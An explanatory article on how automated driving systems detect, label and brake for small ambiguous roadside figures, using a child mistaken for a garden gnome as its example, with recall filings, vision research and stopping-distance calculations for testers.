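# How Self-Driving Cars Handle Small Ambiguous Objects, Such as a Child Mistaken for a Garden Gnome

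## What can go wrong between seeing a small object and braking for it

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Robotaxis use such a system, unlike cars with driver assistance, which a human must supervise. Much of the system's work is finding hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm if the car keeps to its current course and speed, and braking or steering in time. Small objects make this harder because they give the sensors little to measure, and because two that look nearly alike may require quite different driving.

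A self-driving car might encounter a small, still, upright figure in a red hat at the edge of a residential street, about 25 metres ahead. The figure could be a garden gnome or a two-year-old in a woollen hat. This example is hypothetical, and no documented crash appears to have resulted from this exact confusion. It is useful because the gnome and the child match in size, outline, colour and posture, but differ in fine detail and in what they may do next.

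### From sensor readings to braking

Cameras, lidar and radar may all pick up the figure. Cameras record colour and texture at high resolution, so they are the best of the three at telling a face from painted plaster. They do badly at night and in glare, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of how vehicles combine their sensors, and they can only estimate distance. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, and it builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, each one a spot where a pulse struck something. Radar uses radio waves, works through rain and fog and measures speed well, but its picture is coarse. Metal can amplify a radar signal, while wood and glass may stay nearly invisible, according to *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025). Radar also can't use speed to separate a motionless figure from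 the kerb and the hedge.

Lidar misses small objects more often than large ones. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared camera and lidar on nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings, and found that 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians were detected only by the camera, compared with 5.3% of cars. Across all objects, this rate peaked between 10 and 30 metres, where the laser points have already spread apart but the image is still sharp enough. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) used roadside lidar and found that a bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many points as a car at about 40. A toddler has less surface to reflect the laser than most pedestrians, so lidar probably misses toddlers more often than it misses pedestrians on average.

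Detection turns these readings into objects, each with a position and a size. For example, the *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes a neural network that searches the lidar points and scores each candidate object. By default, the software keeps candidates that score at least 0.35. The network also labels each object with a category, such as pedestrian, vehicle or "other". The label must come from the list used in training, and a typical list has no entry for gnomes.

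Tracking links the detections over time into one object with an identity and a velocity. Autoware's tracker updates ten times a second. Path prediction then estimates where the object will move in the next few seconds. Autoware bases this estimate on the lanes of its map, which suits cars. A child standing on a kerb follows no lane and has no velocity to extrapolate, so the prediction has to rely heavily on whether the object is labelled as a pedestrian, who might step off the kerb, or as an ornament.

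Next, the planning software chooses a path and speed by comparing the car's options with the predicted paths of everything else. It slows or stops the car when the estimated risk exceeds a set level, called the braking threshold. Once the car starts braking, its speed, its tyres and the road surface determine how far it still travels.

Autoware also sends its planning software unlabelled obstacle points, which are the lidar points left after the software filters out the ground. These points can make the car stop for a cone or gnome in the lane even if no part of the software has recognised the object.

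*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that giving each stage its own module makes it fairly clear where a failure arose, but that each module passes on a simplified version of the scene and may discard information the next one needs. Mistakes also carry over from one module to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially a collision. Newer systems therefore merge several stages into one trained network. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

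Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, describes its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The company trains the model's parts together, but the model still produces a list of objects as an intermediate step, and a separate layer checks each planned path. The list contains dozens of items, including fire hydrants and traffic cones, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks are hard to inspect. It has a commercial interest in that argument, and Guan and colleagues note that many end-to-end systems also keep some intermediate structure. Still, if a network produces no such list, a tester can't look up what label it gave the figure.

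### Five failures

To a bystander these failures all look the same, since the car did not brake in time. Inside the software they are different events.

A missed detection occurs when the software fails to register an object that is present. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software of 270 vehicles in May 2025 for a defect of this kind. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a stopped robotaxi could, in rare cases, move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The company discovered the defect after an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider. In a less well-documented case involving driver assistance, a Tesla drove into a deer without braking. Sayan Mitra,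 an engineer interviewed in Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, suggested that a grey animal on grey asphalt had given the camera too few features to work with. This is an outsider's guess, and confirming it would require the car's logs.

Mislabelling means that the software reports the object but assigns it the wrong category, as it did repeatedly before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The nearest match among recent recalls concerns a pole. In May 2024 a Waymo pulled over at low speed in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) traces the defect partly to a "low damage score" that the perception software assigned to such objects. The score is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Strictly speaking, then, the software got a property of the pole wrong and not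 necessarily its category. The effect is the one to fear for the child in the red hat: the object is in the software's records, and the car drives on as though it did not matter. (The defect needed other conditions too, among them a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface.)

Software can also detect the figure and then discard the detection as noise. Raindrops and dust produce spurious readings, so developers add filters. Autoware has one for clusters of raindrops and another that deletes a detected object when too few lidar points fall inside it (the minimum is ten by default). A bug report against an earlier release, *obstacle pointcloud based validator node Incorrectly removes the small DetectedObjects (traffic cone)*, describes how the network detected cones only occasionally and the second filter then removed those detections. In the branch of Autoware that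 groups leftover lidar points into objects, one filter drops whatever lies outside the lanes and another drops points that match the stored map. A figure on the verge could disappear from that branch even in plain view, though the main network sends its detections to the tracker separately and might still report it.

A wrong predicted path can cause a crash even when the software has labeled the object correctly. In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway and then stops. When the robotaxi was traveling at more than 40 mph, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep coming, plan its own path on that basis, and have no time to respond when the vehicle stopped. With a child, the software is more likely to make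 the opposite mistake and predict that a still figure will stay still.

Sometimes the software understands the scene correctly and the car still hits the child. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the street between stopped vehicles. According to the federal crash investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo approached at 17 mph, braked and struck her; she reported minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo states that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account confirms the initial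 speed and the braking, but gives no impact speed and does not determine the cause. NHTSA is separately investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution with a school and other children nearby, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). If it did not, the fault was the car's speed when she appeared, and better recognition would not have helped her.

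A tester has to know which of these failures occurred because each needs a different repair. More training images of toddlers won't help if a filter deletes the detections, and loosening that filter won't slow a car that drives too fast past a school. Public filings often don't identify which failure occurred. Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes to either how the software detected the object or how it responded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes Waymos driving into freeway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is more definite. It says that on faster roads a Waymo could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping,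 which suggests that the failure was in the response.

A successful test can mislead in the same way. If the car stops for a child-sized dummy in its lane, it may have braked because of the obstacle points alone, while the label was "other" or missing. If the dummy is on the kerb, where it blocks nothing, the car may have no reason to slow unless the label is right. Testers can find out why the car braked from a time-stamped record of detections, labels, tracks, predicted paths and brake commands, but not from the stopping distance.

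### The child taken for a gnome and the gnome taken for a child

If the software labels a child as an ornament, the car may pass close by at full speed, leaving it less time to react if the child steps out than if it had slowed early. The opposite error, labeling a gnome as a child, is a false alarm that makes the car slow or stop unnecessarily.

False alarms can also cause harm. Researchers at UC Irvine (2022) found that boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones beside the road could make a driverless car stop abruptly. According to a chronology Zoox filed with NHTSA, two of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard in April 2024, one of them for a cyclist beside it, and each time a motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Zoox maintained that the risk was too low to count as a defect but eventually recalled the software.

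Failing to brake for a child can kill the child, while braking for a harmless object usually delays the car by a few seconds and occasionally causes a rear-end collision. This is a reason to slow down even when the car only suspects a hazard, up to a point that depends on how often each error occurs. As Popular Science observes, a car that stopped for every small branch or snowbank would not get far.

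Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, counts mistaking a gnome for a child and mistaking a child for a gnome as equal errors. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, a survey of street-scene datasets by Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), describes two standard measures that separate them. Precision is the share of the software's pedestrian reports that are correct, so mistaking a gnome for a child lowers it. Recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the software finds, which falls when it mistakes a child for a gnome. Testers should ask for recall on small children specifically, because recall for all pedestrians can be high even when the software does poorly on the few who are under a metre tall.

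### The order of an assessment

A tester can assess each stage in the order that data passes through the car. The tester first lists objects that are likely to be unfamiliar to the software, then finds out how far away the sensors and the detector first register something that small, and whether that leaves the car room to stop. Next, the tester examines how the object is labeled, and in particular what the car does when the label is wrong, missing or changing. Finally, the tester examines the braking threshold and the false alarms that result from it.

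Running the system through many recorded and simulated scenes is worthwhile only after this, when the tester knows which outputs to read. Tests with dummies on a closed track show whether the results hold with real sensors and brakes, and crash and recall records from public roads reveal situations that nobody thought to stage. The tester needs to know which failure occurred before choosing a remedy, and then has to repeat the same tests, including the ones with the gnome.

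## Why machines and people read unusual objects differently

To list objects the software may misread, a tester needs some idea of why it misreads them. A two-year-old in a woollen hat may be an unusual object for a trained network, even though few human drivers would call her one. This is because the network can choose only among the labels on its list and can use only the regularities in its training pictures. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on photographs, not from cars, so the percentages below do not carry over to robotaxis, though the kinds of mistake probably do.

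### A fixed label set forces a choice

The classifier, the part of a detector that assigns the label, computes a raw score for each entry in its fixed label set, the closed list from training. A step called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the form that *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) gives, the probability of label $j$ for an image $x$ is

$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_i e^{o_i}}$$

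where $o_j$ is the raw score for label $j$ and the sum runs over every label on the list. The formula rests on a closed-world assumption, namely that whatever the image shows belongs to one of the listed categories.

Take a list with four labels, and a child crouching on the verge in a pointed hat. From the car she makes a low shape that narrows towards the top. The scores here are hypothetical, but a network could well produce something like them:

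| Label | Raw score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 4.0 | 54.60 | 90.3% |
| Pedestrian | 1.5 | 4.48 | 7.4% |
| Cyclist | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |
| Car | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.6% |

The software labels the child a traffic cone with 90% confidence. That figure would be the same if every score were ten points lower, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 90% therefore means that "traffic cone" scored well above the other three labels, not that the child looks much like a cone. The list has no entry for "none of these". Doubling the scores to 8, 3, 0 and −2 would double the margins too and raise the confidence to 99.3%.

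If distant blobs in the training pictures turn out to be cones about as often as pedestrians, a network using softmax can learn to give each a probability of about 50%. But *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the network's confidence need not fall when an object is unlike anything in training. The paper cites a proof that in ReLU networks, a very common type, multiplying an input by a large enough number can push the confidence arbitrarily close to certainty. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, so this exact case does not arise on the road, but the proof still rules out any general guarantee that stranger objects get lower confidence.

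Adding an "other" label has limited benefit because developers can train it only on objects they have thought of, such as bins, bushes and perhaps gnomes. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) distinguishes "known unknowns", for which developers have examples but not necessarily names, from "unknown unknowns", which appear nowhere in training. If a child in a costume resembles the bins and bushes more than she resembles the pedestrians in the training set, the system will label her "other".

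A detector that must choose from a fixed set of labels can mislabel an unfamiliar object. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), earlier detectors with no label for goats labeled a goat as a cow, and they labeled a giraffe as a cow, a sheep, a dog or a horse. The paper's own detector, which has an "unknown" label, correctly applied it to both animals. But it also reported unknown objects where there was nothing, and in a car those would be false alarms.

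Many detectors don't use softmax but score each label separately, so all the scores can be low at once. The result then depends on the confidence threshold, such as Autoware's 0.35. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the software can mishandle an unknown object either by giving a known label a score above the threshold or by ignoring the object. The same paper notes that developers usually set the threshold where the detector performs best on familiar categories, without taking unfamiliar objects into account. If every score for the crouching child falls below the threshold, the detector misses the child instead of mislabelling them.

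### Rare poses, clothes and combinations

The cars that collect training pictures mostly pass adults who are walking or standing. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) found that some widely used detectors overfit to their driving datasets, so they do worse on scenes from other sources. The paper adds that general collections of pictures of people probably include a wider range of poses and appearances, and more partly hidden figures.

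Developers can stage rare cases, but only to a limited extent. Around Halloween in 2015, Google had children stand beside its parked prototypes so that the software would get better at recognising them, even in unfamiliar costumes (Korosec, 2015, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*). *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes an image dataset for farm machinery that deliberately includes people falling over and standing on ladders, and a mannequin lying between the trees. Unusual poses still made up only about a sixth of the apple-orchard data and a seventeenth of the orange-grove data.

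Posture matters among ordinary pedestrians too. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), all the detectors missed people more often when their legs were together, and more often from the side than from the front or back. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and hiding the lower body raised it most. These results suggest that detectors would probably also struggle with a child who is crouching with her legs folded under her, or whose legs are hidden by a long cloak. This would add to the separate gap in detection between children and adults.

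*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured how pose affects recognition. The study showed people and image-recognition networks 3D models of 51 familiar objects, both upright and at odd angles, against an empty background, and asked them to choose between two names for each. Guessing would score 50%. Five networks, all among the best available for this task, averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.0% on upright objects and 98.9% on rotated ones.

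The comparison is somewhat biased against the machines, because the researchers chose 45 of the 96 rotated images from those that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. On the images that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80%, still a large drop for objects that had only been rotated.

Clothes, poses and carried objects also appear in many combinations. A training set may include thousands of pictures of children and thousands of umbrellas, but very few of children mostly hidden by an umbrella. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than any collection of pictures, so a tester can nearly always find one that is missing.

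### Texture, shape and background

A network can misidentify even an object that is well represented in its training data if it has learned to recognise that object by different features than people use. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, and both they and four networks assigned it to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, did so 22.1% of the time.

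The researchers then trained the same network on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the answer. The share of answers that matched the object's shape rose to 81%, so the preference for texture was not built into the network's design.

A network that relies on surface texture could distinguish a gnome from a child quite well up close, because painted plaster looks different from wool clothing. A child is at risk when their surface looks unusual for a person, such as a toddler in a furry bear suit. Distance is also a risk, since fine texture is the first thing to disappear from a small image.

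Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the finding and the method. They point out that the combined images carry over some contour and colour along with the texture, and that the texture also fills the background, which gives it more area than the shape. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disturb shape, they cut the image into squares and shuffled them, using a coarse grid to disrupt the overall outline ("global shape") and a fine grid to disrupt the contours of parts ("local shape"). The table gives accuracy as a share of what each viewer scored on the unaltered images. CLIP is a network that learned from images paired with text.

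| Viewer | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling small parts reduced the performance of the network with basic training far more than smoothing texture did. The test has weaknesses (shuffled squares add edges that no real object has, and only twenty people took part), but the older method looks less reliable. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also found that many of the combined images are hard for both people and machines to recognise. The two camps still agree that networks of that generation depended on small local details, whether of surface or of contour, and that people coped better when those details were gone.

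Background can also cause errors. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it at many positions in another and ran detectors on the results. An elephant pasted into a living room went undetected at some positions and was labelled a chair at another. It also caused detectors to miss a cup and mistake a chair for a couch elsewhere in the room. Across 29 pictures, by a fairly loose measure, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at about 21% of positions. Where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%.

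In one example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. When the researchers blanked out everything inside the detection rectangle except the cat, the label became "cat", and when they then put random noise outside the rectangle, it became "dog". A detector computes its label from everything in the rectangle, and often from some of the area around it, so a large box in a child's arms can influence how the child is labelled. The study tested 2018 detectors on pasted objects with unnaturally sharp edges, so its error rates are not a guide to current detectors. But the influence of surroundings is still a good reason to test the same figure against more than one background.

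### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap between machines and people has narrowed considerably on plain object recognition. The last row of the table above is nearly identical to the first. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words, also choose shape more often than older networks do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the 2018 images using multiple-choice questions, and the models chose shape 53% to 74% of the time. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to an image network's training shifts it from texture towards shape.

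Besides language, training that imitates the way eyesight matures can lead networks to rely more on shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) started training networks on blurred, low-contrast, pale images, which gradually became sharper. With the strongest version of this schedule, ResNet-50 answered by shape 90% of the time, compared with 34% after ordinary training on the same pictures. A milder version reached 70% and slightly improved overall accuracy.

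Results are more mixed for objects in odd poses. Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models on their rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people, GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, worse than guessing. All of these models are now old.

The gap between people and machines is widest when a familiar object has something wrong with it. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and a version with an altered number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In more than three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models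 gave the usual number for that object. They made this error much more often when a part had been removed than when one had been added. For a four-legged animal with three legs, the typical wrong answer was four.

Counting ears is a different task from driving, and newer models may do better. Still, the pattern matters for a figure in a red hat. If a network classifies the figure as a gnome from its hat and posture, it may give too little weight to details that contradict the label, such as an open hand where a gnome would hold a fishing rod.

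*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that models were much worse than people at matching shapes. The models did worst on abstract shapes that don't belong to any familiar object, which people matched almost perfectly. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that frontier models are weak at basic visual tasks that children aged three to twelve can solve, such as telling similar figures apart.

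Machines and people also differ in which pictures they get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy, then compared human and model errors at each level of difficulty. Vision-language models most consistently came closest to the human pattern, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's. This may be the most useful result for testers, because someone who picks hard scenes by eye will pick scenes that are hard for people and miss some that are hard only for the software.

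Testers also cannot assume that different models share the same weaknesses. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested people and current open-weight models (those whose internals anyone can download) on seven conflicts between cues. When a picture showed one object and a word across it named another, people chose the object 67.5% of the time. Models in the Qwen3.5 family chose it between 29.4% and 96.5% of the time, depending on their size. When coarse and fine detail disagreed, people went with the coarse detail about 80% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 44% of the time. A new version of a car's perception software could differ from the old one just as much, so the new version will not necessarily pass a test that the old one passed.

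### Flat pictures that pass for people

A camera image has no depth, and a good photograph of a person can produce almost the same pixels as the person. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes a case, found by the simulation company Cognata, in which image-recognition software mistook cyclists pictured on the back doors of a van for real ones. Lidar would have measured a flat panel there, which is the article's reason for carrying several kinds of sensor.

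A car with several kinds of sensor can still mistake a picture for a person. In what they call phantom experiments, security researchers projected pictures onto the road or showed them on a roadside screen. A Tesla under driver assistance slowed for a projected pedestrian, although the car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors and the projection had no depth. The researchers attribute the error to training images that contained only real objects, so the network learned to match a person's outline and colours and never had to tell a person from a picture of one. For road signs, they found that separate checks on depth, lighting, surface and surroundings caught nearly all the fakes.

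A picture of a person on a bus advertisement can cause a false alarm, making the car brake even when nobody is trying to fool it. The opposite error is also worth testing, because software taught to disregard printed people may also disregard a real child standing in front of a mural.

### What people use instead, and where they fail

A driver who is unsure about the figure can use more than its outline, including depth. Having two eyes helps the driver judge depth at short range. As the car moves, near things also shift across the view faster than far ones, so a child in front of a wall shifts against it, while a figure on a poster moves with the wall. A driver who can judge the distance can also judge the figure's size, and can usually tell a garden gnome from a child because most gnomes are much shorter than a two-year-old. A car with lidar should judge both depth and size better than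 a person, provided that enough laser points land on the figure.

Signs of life are harder for software to use. People notice a head turning or weight moving from one foot to the other. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey of the field, likewise cites gait and the relative shift of near and far objects as key to detecting people reliably. Detecting either requires several images in sequence. A child standing still has no gait, and she may not move at all over half a second.

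People also use their knowledge of where things belong. Gnomes stand on lawns and beside ponds, often in groups, and hardly ever on a kerb facing the traffic. A ball on the road suggests that a child is near. A network can learn these patterns if its training pictures contain them, but the pasted elephant shows how badly an unfamiliar setting can mislead it. People, too, take longer to recognise objects in unfamiliar settings, but they usually succeed.

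People need time to recognise rotated objects, though. Ollikka and colleagues repeated their test with brief glimpses, each followed by visual noise. People named 88.4% of the rotated objects correctly after 150 milliseconds, but only 69.8% after 40 milliseconds, about as poor as the networks. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average. A car at 30 km/h travels nearly 17 metres in that time, so a driver who needs two seconds to recognise a figure 25 metres ahead has already covered most of the distance.

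The networks and people made different kinds of mistakes. The networks labeled a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, while people saw from the whole structure that it could not be one. People who had only a glimpse had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks picked up the pattern on its surface and did not have this trouble. The networks' errors were also far more similar to each other than to people's, so a second network of the same kind may be a poor check on the first.

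Real drivers do worse than people in a laboratory. Crash researchers use the phrase "looked but failed to see" for collisions in which a driver looks in the right direction and pulls out anyway, typically into the path of a cyclist or motorcyclist. The usual explanation is that the driver was checking for cars and did not register anything else. Participants in the laboratory experiments sat still, knew that an object was coming and had nothing else to do. Their 98.9% is the best that people can manage, and a tired driver at dusk would not come near it. A car's sensors cover the whole scene all the time, so a fair comparison has to count in the car's favor the cases in which a driver would not notice the child at all.

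### Missing data or missing understanding

Researchers disagree about whether networks misidentify children in unusual poses or costumes because they lack data or because they lack some understanding of what a child is. If the problem is data, training on more pictures of crouching and costumed children should close the gap with people. Otherwise, the networks will still make mistakes when a child wears a costume that the training data didn't include.

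There is strong evidence that training data contributes to the difference. Geirhos and colleagues turned a network's preference for texture into a preference for shape by changing only the training pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that a modern training recipe more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained when they shuffled local shape. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that very large networks with very large training sets, up to 3.6 billion images, are "quite robust" to odd poses, but it describes deliberately collecting odd poses on that scale as impractical.

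However, one of those very large networks still fell from 100% to 70.1% on the rotated objects that Ollikka and colleagues used. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect a training set to contain every pair of objects that might appear together, and that people do not need to see every pair. The most telling evidence comes from Alzahrani and colleagues, who looked inside the models and found that they had some of the visual information needed for the right count but made too little use of it. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points, and letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised it by 3.8. More training pictures would not obviously fix this problem.

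Lu and colleagues take a position between the two. They trained their networks on the same pictures as the ordinary ones, and the order of blur, contrast and colour made the difference. When they shuffled that order, the networks gave fewer answers based on shape. How a network learns seems to matter as well as how much data it is trained on.

"Understanding" is too vague a word to test, but developers can test whether more training data fixes the errors. They could, for example, add ten kinds of costume to the training set and try the software on ten others. If it improves equally on both groups, the problem was mostly a lack of data. Results so far suggest that missing data explains much of the trouble with rare poses and clothes, but less of the trouble with objects that conflict with the patterns the network has learned.

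### Objects to test

Each object below is meant to test one or more of these causes. The last column gives a comparison that helps identify which cause is responsible. For the children, a tester would use dummies or recordings.

| Test object | Why the software may misread it | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching child | Rare pose, legs out of sight, outline close to a cone or a bag | The same dummy standing, in the same clothes and place |
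| Child in costume | Surface, colours and outline unlike those of people in training | The same pose in everyday clothes |
| Child carrying something large | The load covers the body and shares its detection box | The child without the load, and the load alone on the ground |
| Doll | Human shape at the wrong size, no movement | A child dummy twice as tall at twice the distance |
| Statue, including a gnome | Human shape that is solid, so depth does not give it away | A child dummy of the same height and colours |
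| Printed figure | Outline and colours of a person without depth | A flat cut-out standing free, and a real-sized dummy in front of the print |

A 45-centimetre doll at 12.5 metres appears as tall in the camera image as a 90-centimetre child at 25 metres, so a system that labels both "pedestrian" is probably not using distance to work out size. The free-standing cut-out is included because it is a real obstacle. Unlike stopping for a print on a parked van, stopping for a cut-out in the car's lane is not an error.

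Every object should appear against at least two backgrounds, and the tester should log the software's label throughout the car's approach, since a label that is right at 10 metres may have been wrong at 30. It also helps to ask the developer which objects were in the training data, because a correct label for a costume used in training shows only that the network learned that costume. People are poor judges of what is hard for a network, so the tester should choose some objects by running the software on a large pool of candidates and keeping the ones it gets wrong, including any that look easy.

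## Is a child detected early enough to stop?

If the software labels a child correctly at 10 metres but not at 30, whether that is soon enough depends on the car's speed. The car covers some ground before the brakes take hold, and then more while it slows down:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the reaction time between detecting the child and braking, and $a$ is the deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car travels 6.7 metres before it brakes and 12.8 metres while braking, or about 19.5 metres in all. At 40 mph the total is about 32 metres.

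Those values assume a quick system, good tyres and a dry road. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses a response time of one second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². It notes that some systems can classify and track a new road user in 0.4 seconds or less, but that the brakes also need time to respond.

| Speed | 0.5 s and 7 m/s² | 1 s and 6.5 m/s² |
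|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10 m | 15 m |
| 30 mph | 20 m | 27 m |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 42 m |

If the figure in the red hat, 25 metres ahead, is a child who steps into the road, then on the quicker assumptions a car at 30 mph stops about 5 metres short of her, and a car at 40 mph hits her at about 22 mph. On the slower assumptions, even the car at 30 mph hits her, at about 12 mph. In winter, when deceleration can fall below 1 m/s², stopping from 30 mph takes nearly 100 metres.

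A single detection may not be enough to make the car brake. *Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes a student-built self-driving car whose tracker treated each new object as provisional and dropped it if the detector missed it in one frame. A child whom such a system detects only on and off can get quite close before the car reacts, and at 30 mph the car travels 1.3 metres in each tenth of a second of delay.

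*Zeus* also gives detection distances from a 2019 competition in a mock town. The car detected a child-sized dummy only within 15 metres, but detected the next pedestrian at more than 40. The team attributed the late detection to the dummy's size and its position on the road. They had trained the detector on an adult-sized dummy, not this one. They had also lowered the car's speed to 3 m/s for the course, so 15 metres was more than enough to stop. Under the quicker assumptions above, it would be enough from about 25 mph at most. A robotaxi should do far better than a student car from 2019, but a tester should still ask its developer for the detection distances for children and adults.

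### How large the child appears

The height of an object in a camera image is

$$h = \frac{f \, H}{d}$$

where $H$ is the object's real height, $d$ is its distance and $f$ is the focal length in pixels, meaning the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. Take a camera with a focal length of 1,663 pixels. A child 1 metre tall at 60 metres fills 1,663 × 1 / 60, or about 28 pixels. A 40-centimetre gnome at 24 metres also fills about 28. Height in the image therefore can't separate the two unless the software also knows the distance.

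A single camera can sometimes estimate distance from the point where an object meets the ground. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the gnome's base appears about 104 pixels below the horizon and the child's feet about 42. This method fails when the road slopes or a hedge hides the child's feet.

Lidar has a similar limit on detail. If its rows of laser pulses are 0.2° apart, they are about 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so fewer rows hit a distant child.

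| Object | Distance | Height in the image | Lidar rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.75 m | 60 m | 49 pixels | 8 |
| Adult, 1.75 m | 32 m | 91 pixels | 16 |
| Child, 1 m | 60 m | 28 pixels | 5 |
| Child, 1 m | 32 m | 52 pixels | 9 |
| Child, 1 m | 20 m | 83 pixels | 14 |
| Gnome, 0.4 m | 24 m | 28 pixels | 5 |

The distant child and the nearby gnome also get the same number of rows, but lidar measures their distances. Five rows mean an object roughly a metre tall at 60 metres and about 40 centimetres tall at 24 metres. An error of one row either way is too small to confuse the two.

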